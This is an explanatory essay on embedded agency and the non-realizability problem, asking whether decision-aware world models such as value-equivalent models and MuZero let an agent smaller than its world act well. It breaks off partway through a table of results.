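# Do decision-aware world models solve the non-realizability problem of embedded agents?

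## What is the non-realizability problem, and why do embedded agents face it?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is a warehouse robot whose processor sits in the same building as the shelves it plans around. Most of the mathematical theory of learning agents instead describes an agent that is outside its environment, exchanges signals with it, and can consider every way that environment might be. The theory's guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. An embedded agent has good reason to expect this assumption to fail. The non-realizability problem is this failure and the resulting loss of the guarantees.

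Decision-aware models come from a more practical line of work. Their designers train them to accurately predict quantities that affect decisions, such as how much reward a given way of acting will bring, rather than everything the agent observes. If such a model is enough to act well, an embedded agent may not need a full description of the world, which it cannot hold. Few authors have compared the two literatures, and whether this suggestion works depends on what goes wrong when realizability fails.

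### Agents, environments and values

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from reward by trial and error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of everything so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, based on the history and the latest action.

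Much of the field works with a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the latest observation, called the state, and the action together determine the probability of what comes next, so the agent needs no memory. Chess is close to an MDP because the position on the board matters and how the pieces got there hardly does. Leike gives shopping as an example of a task that doesn't fit, because a shopper has to remember what is missing at home.

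The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted future reward from each state when the agent follows that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. Working out an infinite sum directly is awkward, and the Bellman operator offers a way round. It takes any guess $v$ at the values and returns a new guess by looking one step ahead:

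$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \,\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. If a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and $\gamma = 0.9$, repeatedly applying the operator to a starting guess of 0 gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching the true value of 10. The true value function is the only function the operator leaves unchanged. Since the formula depends on the environment only through $r$ and $p$, a model of an MDP is usually an estimate of those two.

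### What realizability buys

A Bayesian agent that does not know its environment starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing a complete environment, and a prior that assigns probabilities to them. Each observation then shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which it was more likely. A prior that gives the true environment a probability above zero has a "grain of truth", a term from game theory. If the set of hypotheses is countable and every hypothesis has positive prior probability, this condition is equivalent to realizability.

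Even a very small grain of truth is enough for an agent to learn to predict well. Suppose the true environment produces one fixed sequence of bits, and the prior gives it a probability of 1/1024. The agent's forecast is a weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts, so the probability it gives to the true sequence can never drop below 1/1024. Whenever the agent bets on the wrong bit, it has given the right bit a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the true sequence. Ten halvings bring that probability down to 1/1024, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes. Leike gives this argument for deterministic sequences, and for random ones cites a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, which shows that with a grain of truth, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, even for events that depend on the whole infinite future.

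The result also applies to values, so the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value. The guarantee covers only that policy, because the agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes and can stay wrong about them forever.

### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain why an embedded agent should not count on a grain of truth. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He is outside the game and clever enough to hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. A fully detailed model of that environment would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, and that part alone would be as big as Emmy, leaving no room for the rest of the world.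 Bayesian reasoning requires a large collection of complete hypotheses, so that observations can rule out the false ones, but Emmy cannot store even one.

Alexei has a formal counterpart in AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments. Each one's prior probability halves with every extra bit in the program that produces it, and AIXI picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The class is so large that *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes the assumption that it contains the true environment as rather weak. But the assumption is strong for an embedded agent, because AIXI is uncomputable and so a world that contains an AIXI is not one of AIXI's hypotheses. Hutter raised this difficulty in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), noting that when two AIXIs meet, neither is a computable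 environment for the other.

The most direct way to embed AIXI in its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this version and find that the learning problem is unrealizable, because the actions come from a process outside the hypothesis class. They prove that the predictor can fail even in a very simple environment that returns each action bit to the agent as its observation. For some action sequences, the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct observations falls towards zero, whereas a grain of truth would have kept it above a fixed positive bound. The proof removes a guarantee but does not show that an embedded AIXI would behave badly. The sequences are adversarial, and AIXI might never choose them. A standard rescaling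 of the predictor's probabilities also restores learning in deterministic environments.

### What fails without it

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that watches coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as $(h+1)/(N+2)$ after $h$ heads in $N$ flips. If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast possible with a fixed bias.

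Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 0.67, but the next eight flips are all tails. It has then seen 10 tails in 15 flips and gives tails a probability of 11/17, or 0.65, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that won't appear in the next run, and it takes roughly a third of that run to start favoring the correct outcome. More data makes this worse in one respect, because the agent's distribution over biases narrows as $N$ grows. The agent becomes steadily more certain of a bias near 2/3, then of one near 1/3, then of 2/3 again.

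Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of oscillation first among the possible failures. The agent may also lose calibration, so that events it gives a 70% chance no longer happen about 70% of the time. It may estimate a mean arbitrarily badly, estimate hidden variables badly, or misidentify what causes what.

Statisticians call this condition misspecification and have studied milder and harsher forms of it. In the mild form, which *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* analyses, probability gathers around the available model closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is roughly the extra forecasting loss from using one distribution when the data come from another. But the closest model can still be useless for the analyst's purpose. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) considers a bell curve fitted to data that do not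 follow one. The inference settles on the same curve whatever quantity the analyst wants to know, and that curve's predictions of quantiles can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Decision-aware models could help here because they choose an approximation to suit its purpose.

*Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) presents a worse case, in which the agent's probabilities never settle on the closest model even though that model starts with substantial prior weight. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that in this case most of the probability stays on bad models forever, but keeps shifting from one bad model to another. The influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, at least in models with finitely many parameters, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*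 (2026), a review of the field, notes that the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

The agent keeps one guarantee even when none of its hypotheses is true. For any hypothesis $h$ with prior probability $w(h)$, the agent's weighted average gives every sequence of observations at least $w(h)$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. The agent's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/w(h))$. This is the argument about ten mistakes, with an arbitrary hypothesis in place of the truth. Because of this guarantee, Demski and Garrabrant resist the usual reading that AIXI assumes a computable world. AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. Similarly, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the best fixed bias in the doubling runs, although the best fixed bias predicts poorly there.

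Nobody has proved a matching bound for AIXI's actions, and Leike's point about untried actions may explain why. When an agent only predicts, it can score every hypothesis on every observation because they all predict the same data. But an agent's actions change the data it sees. An agent that turns left never sees what it would have earned by turning right, so it cannot limit its losses relative to the path it did not take.

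The positive results about action that Demski and Garrabrant cite all assume realizability. Almost by definition, AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior. An agent using Thompson sampling repeatedly draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike proves that, in the long run, such an agent does as well as the optimal policy.

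AIXI can fail even when its hypotheses include the truth. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior that makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from some chosen policy. As long as that policy yields a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never tests that expectation. In a task that rewards each correct guess of a bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that guesses one bit in three correctly, worse than tossing a coin, even as its estimate of that policy's future reward becomes accurate. The known guarantees about action therefore require other conditions in addition to realizability.

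### Is a full hypothesis really out of reach?

The argument about Emmy has a gap if it is read as a proof, because an agent smaller than its world may still hold a complete description of that world. A larger thing doesn't always need a longer description, so a part need not have a shorter description than the whole. The rule "alternate black and white" covers a chessboard of a billion squares, and it is shorter than a list of the colours in one corner. An agent can even store an exact program for a world that includes the agent, much as a quine (a program that prints its own source code) contains what it needs to reproduce itself. Demski and Garrabrant concede something close to this when they write that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

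The argument is stronger when it concerns computation instead of storage. Gelb uses "irreflexivity" to mean that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. To update by Bayes' rule, an agent must compute the probability of the latest observation under each hypothesis, so it does at least as much computing as its most demanding hypothesis. A world that contains the agent does all the agent's computing and more.

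A construction that Leike takes from Shane Legg makes the limit exact. Given any predictor, build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is deterministic, and anyone with a copy of the predictor can generate it with a little extra computation. But the predictor cannot have a grain of truth about it, because the probability it gives to the sequence so far at least halves with every bit and eventually falls below any positive number.

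Still, an agent may be able to learn which hypothesis is true without running it. A reader's comment under Gelb's post gives the example of an unknown function that labels each graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) with a number. The first hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the second is that it is the size of the largest group with no two points joined. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number in general. But a learner that can choose its own graphs can ask for the label of one in which all $n$ points are joined to one another. If the label is $n$, the first hypothesis is true, and if it is 1, the second is. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class of hypotheses, not on how hard it is to compute any one of them.

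Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, grants the point but calls it mostly immaterial. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions (a credal set) as well as a single distribution. Kosoy replies that, outside contrived examples, a class that an agent can feasibly learn seldom contains hypotheses that the agent cannot feasibly evaluate. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that any class can be specified in practice, can feasibly be learned, and also includes an exact description of the real universe. People build learning agents because they do not know most of what the agent will need to know, so the class has to be very broad and can have little knowledge built into it.

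This claim is plausible but unproven, and anyone who doubts it could respond with an example of such a class. The graph example also has a limit that is missing from the exchange. Even a learner that has found the true hypothesis cannot use it to compute the label of a large, tangled graph.

### Size, response and computation

"The world is too big for the agent" covers several difficulties, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss under separate headings. A proposal can address one without addressing the others.

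The simplest reason is that the world contains more detail than the agent can hold in memory, even if nothing in the world responds to the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that an environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent it contains. Such an agent may be unable to learn one fixed best solution, and should keep adjusting an approximate one as its circumstances change.

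Non-realizability also arises because the world responds to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road while the construction crew looks at the map and builds the road to prove it wrong. No amount of memory would help the mapmaker. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves, when both players try to win and can predict each other better than chance. In such games, it may be inconsistent, not just unrealistic, to assume that every player's hypotheses include the truth about the others. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if this assumption is met, agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's come to predict one another consistently. They treat meeting the assumption as a central and non-trivial challenge, and their solution relies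 on reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about machines that can themselves consult the device.

The remaining difficulty is the agent's limited ability to compute what its own beliefs imply, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss as logical uncertainty. A textbook Bayesian agent knows every consequence of every hypothesis it holds. A real agent could run out of time before it predicted tomorrow's events, even if it had the true laws of physics in memory and its world were small enough to write down and unaffected by its forecasts.

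## What must a decision-aware model get right, and what may it leave out?

A decision-aware model must be right about whatever affects the values of the policies an agent is choosing between, but it may omit everything else or get it wrong. If the part it must get right is small enough to fit inside an embedded agent, decision-aware models solve the problem of the world being too large to model, whether or not they also solve the problems of a world that responds to the agent and of the agent's limited computation.

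### Weighing errors by their effect on value

Most methods learn a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this "an overkill" because it ignores the decisions the model is for. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, scores a model by how far its errors shift the expected value of the next state. It goes back to a 2016 workshop paper, *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model Learning in Reinforcement Learning*.

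Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with driving. A driver needs to know how likely pedestrians are to step into the road, but not what the clouds will do. To put invented numbers on this, suppose there are three possible next states, and compare two models:

| Next state | Value | True probability | Model A | Model B |
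|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, blue sky | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Clear road, clouds | 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian in the road | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Expected value | | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Maximum likelihood favors model B, whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is about 0.03, against 0.55 for model A. But model A gets the expected value exactly right, because all its errors are about the sky. For a value function $v$, the value-aware error of a model $\hat p$ in state $s$ under action $a$ is

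$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \big[\,p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big]\, v(s')\Big|$$

The training loss is the mean square of this error over states and actions. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) explains that a model with zero loss can replace the environment when the agent applies the Bellman operator to $v$.

The agent does not know the value function while it is still learning the model, so the 2017 method minimizes the worst error over a set of functions that the planner might use. How much the model may leave out depends on that set. Farahmand gives an extreme case in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018). If the set contains only constant functions, all states are worth the same, so every model has zero loss however badly it predicts. Farahmand also shows that the value-aware error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the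 largest absolute value of $v$, where KL is the model's divergence from the truth. A model that predicts everything accurately is therefore good enough for any bounded value function, but it may be far more than the planner needs.

The worst case is often hard to compute, so Farahmand's iterative version fits the model to the value guesses that arise during planning. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a guess at the values and improves it by repeated Bellman updates. In each round, the agent refits the model to be accurate for the current guess, then uses it for one update to produce the next guess.

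Value-aware losses can also mislead an agent early in learning. Voelcker and colleagues point out that an agent's value estimates for unexplored states are often nonsense, so the model can get a low loss by predicting a completely wrong state whose estimated value happens to match that of the correct one. Their method returns to comparing predicted states with observed ones, but counts errors more heavily in dimensions where the estimated value changes steeply.

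### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), turned this idea into a definition. They fix a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, each of which assigns a number to every state. A model is value equivalent (VE) to the environment if its Bellman operator $\tilde T_\pi$ gives the same results as the environment's operator on these sets:

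$$\tilde T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V$$

Each added policy or function imposes more equations on the model, so enlarging either set can only shrink the class of VE models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. Under a policy that always chooses action $a$, the Bellman update at state $s$ is $r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s' \mid s,a)$ for a function that is 1 in state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere, and $r(s,a)$ for a function that is 0 everywhere. A model that matches both updates has the right reward and the right probability of reaching $s'$. Repeating this for every action and every next state fixes the whole model.

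The collapse does not require every conceivable policy. If an environment has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and the agent knows the rewards, then $|A|$ policies and $|S|$ functions suffice, provided that none of them is redundant. With only $m$ policies and $k$ functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions in which a VE model's transition probabilities can still vary is at most

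$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

The product $mk$ means that a new function constrains the model more when the set already contains many policies.

Maximum likelihood can miss a VE model even when the agent can represent one. The proof, in the paper's supplement, uses models that can adjust only the probability of staying in each state and must split the remaining probability equally among the other states. Suppose that from state B the agent stays with probability 0.5, moves to A with probability 0.4, and moves to C with probability 0.1. Maximum likelihood sets the probability of staying to 0.5, which leaves A and C with 0.25 each. But if the only function that matters is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, the agent should set the probability of staying to 0.2. The model then gives A the correct probability of 0.4, and its errors about B and C don't affect the function's expected value.

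### Proper value equivalence

VE leaves the designer with a choice of functions, and a generous choice brings the agent back to modeling everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove this choice. They first define order-$k$ value equivalence, which compares the model with the environment after $k$ Bellman updates instead of one:

$$\mathcal M^k(\Pi, \mathcal V) = \{\tilde m : \tilde T_\pi^k v = T_\pi^k v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal V\}$$

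A model in this class may be wrong about a single step if its errors cancel out over $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, repeated updates carry any starting function towards the policy's value function, so it no longer matters which functions the designer chose. In the limit, the condition concerns value functions alone:

$$\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

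Here $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value function of policy $\pi$ in the model. Models in this class are proper value equivalent (PVE) for the policies in $\Pi$.

The PVE class can have many members even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Suppose a robot ends its shift at one of two chargers, where the reward is the same whatever it does there. It is equally likely to reach either charger, but its model always predicts the left one. PVE still allows this model, because the two chargers have the same value under every policy. VE with all functions rules it out, because a function that is 1 at the left charger and 0 at the right one has a different expected value under the model than in reality.

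Grimm and colleagues found more surprising PVE models in four rooms, a grid of connected rooms in which an agent walks to a goal. One model includes many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but the errors balance out, so every policy still has its true value.

All these models lead to an optimal policy when $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that picks a single action in each state. If the model gives each of these policies its true value in every state, it also ranks them correctly, so the best policy in the model is also best in the environment. Policies that randomize can be left out because a finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and leaving them out can enlarge the class of models further. But without more information about the environment, the designer cannot safely drop any deterministic policy, since it might be the only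 optimal one.

The guarantee is strong, but its conditions are hard to meet. An environment has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, and the direct way to train a PVE model is to compare the values it gives these policies with their true values, which the agent has to estimate from data. The guarantee also implies that a model's accuracy depends on its purpose. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, apply this lesson to current models that generate video for robots. They argue that researchers should declare which policies, values and outcomes a model is meant to support, and that realistic video is weak evidence that it supports them.

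### How MuZero trains

MuZero is the best-known system that fits this description. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it at DeepMind to play board games and Atari video games without access to their rules. Its model consists of three functions, which the system learns together:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as the screen or the board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
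- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search inside this model, trying out sequences of actions and exploring the promising ones further. It runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. The search produces a better policy than the prediction function alone, along with an estimate of the current state's value. MuZero draws its action from the search policy and stores what happened. Training then works as follows:

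1. Take a stored sequence of play and choose a moment $t$ in it.
2. Turn the observations up to $t$ into a hidden state.
3. Feed the next five actions that MuZero actually took into the dynamics function, one at a time, and collect the predicted rewards, values and policies along the way.
4. Compare each predicted reward with the reward that followed, and each predicted policy with the search policy at that point in the game.
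5. Compare each predicted value with what the agent went on to earn. In board games this is the final result. In Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them.
6. Adjust all three functions at once to reduce the errors.

The loss adds up these errors over the initial state and the $K = 5$ steps that follow:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf p_t^k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

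The loss compares targets with predictions for rewards, values and policies, in that order, with the target first in each pair. The last term discourages large parameters $\theta$. The loss doesn't compare predicted screens with real ones, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. It need not correspond to the game's true state either. But the loss doesn't force the model to discard irrelevant details, and a large network may well keep some.

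In 2019, this was enough for MuZero to play Go slightly better than its predecessor, AlphaZero, which was given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even at 10 seconds per move, although searches in training took only about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search helped less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there.

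Grimm and colleagues connect this training to PVE. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that MuZero's expected loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared PVE error, so reducing the loss limits the error. However, the proof covers only the policy MuZero is following, while the optimality guarantee needs the model to be accurate for every deterministic policy. The theorem therefore explains only part of MuZero's success, and leaves open how accurate the model is for policies MuZero has not followed. Adding a loss for the values of past policies gave a small improvement across the 57 Atari games.

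### Eleven bits and four numbers

A small example shows how much a model might leave out. Suppose a warehouse robot's state consists of eleven bits. One records whether the aisle ahead is blocked, and the other ten record which of ten ceiling lamps are on. The robot can wait or drive. Its reward and the aisle's next state depend only on the aisle's current state and the robot's action.

Eleven bits allow $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states. For each state and action, a full transition model lists the probabilities of 2,048 next states. They add up to 1, so 2,047 of them are free. The full model therefore has

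$$2{,}048 \times 2{,}047 \times 2 = 8{,}384{,}512$$

free parameters. A model of the aisle alone has 4, because it needs only the probability that the aisle will be blocked next, for each of two aisle states and two actions. Every additional lamp makes the full model about four times larger. With twenty more lamps it would have about nine quintillion parameters, and the aisle model would still have 4.

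The comparison somewhat overstates the aisle model's advantage, because the full table allows for any interaction among the lamps. If each bit depended only on its own previous value and the robot's action, a designer who knew this could describe all eleven bits with 44 numbers. But this shorter description requires knowing how the lamps behave, whereas the aisle model works however complex their behavior is.

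The four numbers give correct values only for policies that ignore the lamps. The value of the policy "drive when the third lamp is on", for example, depends on how often that lamp will be on, which the aisle model cannot predict. A single Bellman update with the aisle model is still correct under any policy, provided the function being updated depends only on the aisle. But under the lamp policy, the updated function depends on the lamp, so the next update requires predicting the lamp. Under a policy that ignores the lamps, each update produces another function of the aisle alone, so no update requires predicting the lamps.

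The restriction does no harm if the robot only needs an optimal policy. The lamps never affect the reward or the aisle, so responding to them has no benefit. Only four deterministic policies ignore the lamps, and at least one of them is optimal. The general PVE guarantee would require the model to be right about all $2^{2048}$ deterministic policies. Four are enough here because someone has already specified that the lamps are irrelevant.

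Grimm and colleagues prove a general result for states that split into two parts, where the values of all the policies under consideration depend only on the first part. The PVE class is then strictly larger than the class of models that are VE for the same policies and all functions. In the extra models, the second part can have any dynamics.

### The case that size does not matter

The robot example suggests a general reply to the argument about Emmy, the agent who cannot hold a model of a world that contains her. The description an agent needs grows with its decision problem rather than with the size of the world. Suppose we replaced the lamps with the positions of all the dust particles in the warehouse. As long as the dust affected neither the reward nor anything else that affects the reward, the robot would still need only four numbers, and it would lose no reward by being smaller than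 its world.

Many worlds do not divide so neatly, but the agent's own limits also reduce what it needs. Grimm and colleagues consider an agent that represents value functions as weighted sums of $d$ fixed features:

$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s)$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ assigns a number to every state, and the agent can adjust only the weights. Bellman updates depend on the next state only through its expected value. A model that gives the right expected value for each feature also gives the right expected value for every weighted sum of the features. Grimm and colleagues conclude that if a model is VE for the features, under the policies the agent can represent, it serves this agent as well as any other model, including a perfect one.

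They do not discuss embedded agents, but their remark supports a strong argument about them. Any value function that an embedded agent uses has to fit inside the agent. If the agent has room for only $d$ features, it could not use a model's accuracy about anything beyond those features, so it does not need the complete model that it is too small to hold.

One limit of this argument is that a model can be as useful to an agent as a perfect model would be, yet the agent may still act badly because its features are poor. Matching a perfect model's usefulness seems a fair standard for an embedded agent, since no agent can use distinctions it has no room to represent. But this standard is weaker than the optimality that realizability was meant to secure.

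The other limit is the number of situations the model has to cover. With $d$ features, the model needs only $d$ expected values for each state-action pair, instead of a probability for every next state. But it may still need them for every pair, and the robot has 4,096 pairs. That number falls to four only because the lamps do not affect the aisle. If a thousand details of the world each slightly affected the aisle, the agent could keep its features simple and still have so many cases to cover that it would have to approximate.

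### How much can a limited agent afford to ignore?

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) offer a theory of that approximation in *Deciding What to Model*. They describe a bounded agent that faces an overwhelmingly complex environment and may be unable to learn even one exactly VE model. They use rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses some detail. When a photograph is compressed into a smaller file, for example, the rate is the number of bits the file keeps, and the distortion measures how much worse the picture becomes.

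Their version compresses the environment. The distortion of a simplified model is the largest squared difference between its Bellman updates and the true ones, over all states and the chosen policies and functions. A model with zero distortion is exactly value equivalent to the environment for those policies and functions. If an agent can acquire and retain only $R$ bits about its environment, $D(R)$ is the smallest expected distortion it can achieve. Removing policies or functions from the chosen sets never increases the number of bits needed for a given distortion, which corresponds to the VE class growing as those sets shrink.

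Their algorithm adds a step to Thompson sampling. After drawing an environment from its current beliefs, the agent simplifies it, using the best compression for those beliefs. It then follows the policy that is optimal in the simplified model, observes the result, and updates its beliefs. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, its expected regret, meaning the reward it loses relative to an optimal policy, is at most

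$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R} \;+\; 2KH\sqrt{D(R)}$$

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified model. The constant $\bar\Gamma$ limits how much regret the agent accepts for each unit of information it gains. This term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term is the regret caused by the simplification, and its average per episode does not shrink. For example, if $D(R)$ is 0.0001 and an episode has 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the simplification adds at most 0.2 to the regret per episode, out of a possible 10.

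By this result, an agent can be far too small to model its world fully and still do nearly as well as possible, if a few bits capture most of what matters for value. Whether they do depends on how quickly importance falls off across the parts of the environment. Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the favorable case with an agent that acts in $N$ environments at once, where the rewards in the $n$th lie between 0 and $1/n$. They suggest that the agent can learn the first few and neglect the rest. However, $1/n$ shrinks slowly. If the rewards came close to these limits in a million environments, the first thousand would account for only about 52% of the total. If the limits were $1/n^2$ instead, the first thousand would account for more than 99.9%.

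*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) argues that limits on an agent's time or computation can also be expressed as a limit on how much information it can use. But the algorithm is still idealized. Its regret bound assumes that a finite $\bar\Gamma$ exists, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave that question to future work, along with how to run the algorithm in large environments. More importantly for an embedded agent, the algorithm starts from a prior over complete environments and draws one in every episode before simplifying it. So although the bound limits how much the agent has to learn about its world, the agent may still have to hold more than that in memory to decide what to learn.

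### Tests with limited models

Early experiments showed that value-aware training helps most when a model is too small for its task. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared VE training with maximum likelihood in four rooms, catch (a game about catching a falling ball), and cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With each method, they trained a model on data from a policy that chose actions at random, used the model to find a new policy, and tested that policy in the real environment.

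The experiments limited the models by restricting their rank. In four rooms and catch, a model of rank $k$ must route every transition through $k$ intermediate categories, so a low-rank model loses many distinctions between states. The cart-pole models were neural networks with a similar restriction between layers. Across 30 runs, value-equivalent (VE) models led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models in four rooms and catch at every setting shown, and the gap was widest under the tightest limits. VE models also did better overall in cart-pole. The theory had mostly assumed that an exactly value-equivalent model was available, but these experiments did not guarantee one.

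Later work found the same pattern. In a 2021 test on four rooms, Grimm and colleagues trained rank-limited models to be PVE either for all policies or only for deterministic ones. As the permitted rank fell, the less demanding deterministic target led to better policies. Voelcker and colleagues tried their value-weighted loss on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When they shrank the model, performance stayed stable with their loss but quickly deteriorated with maximum likelihood. When they added 15 irrelevant dimensions to the robot's observations, the agent trained by maximum likelihood did no better than one acting at random, while the one trained with their loss could still move forward a little. Its performance also fell sharply, so the loss reduced the harm from irrelevant detail but did not remove it.

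These comparisons change the whole training method, so they do not isolate the effect of where a model's errors fall. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolates this effect by holding the total error nearly fixed and moving it between relevant and irrelevant parts of the state. The agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in an 8-by-8 grid. The state has twelve dimensions. The six relevant ones give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a color, a bit that flips at every step, and two distracting objects.

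The researchers made 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, combining eight noise levels on the relevant dimensions with six on the irrelevant ones. They tested each model with the same planner over 10 random seeds of 30 episodes. Two of the models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on irrelevant dimensions reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model, while the one with most of its error on relevant dimensions succeeded in 37%.

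Wang and colleagues then added seven learned models, ranked all 55 by error and by success, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose. The correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant dimensions. Among the 48 noise models alone, the correlation for relevant error was −0.98.

This result follows partly from the design. The planner reads only the relevant dimensions and scores them with the exact optimal values, so noise elsewhere cannot affect its choices, as the authors prove. The experiment is more useful for showing how poorly total error can predict success. It also shows that which dimensions are relevant depends on the task. The color had no effect in the original task, but in a second task it determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on the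 color succeeded in 97% of episodes in the original task and 82% in the second. A model with similar noise on the flipping bit stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly higher.

The learned models complicate the picture. Five of them were neural networks that the researchers trained on the same amount of data, with different emphasis on the relevant dimensions:

| Emphasis in training | Success | Total error | Relevant error |
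|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions equally | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
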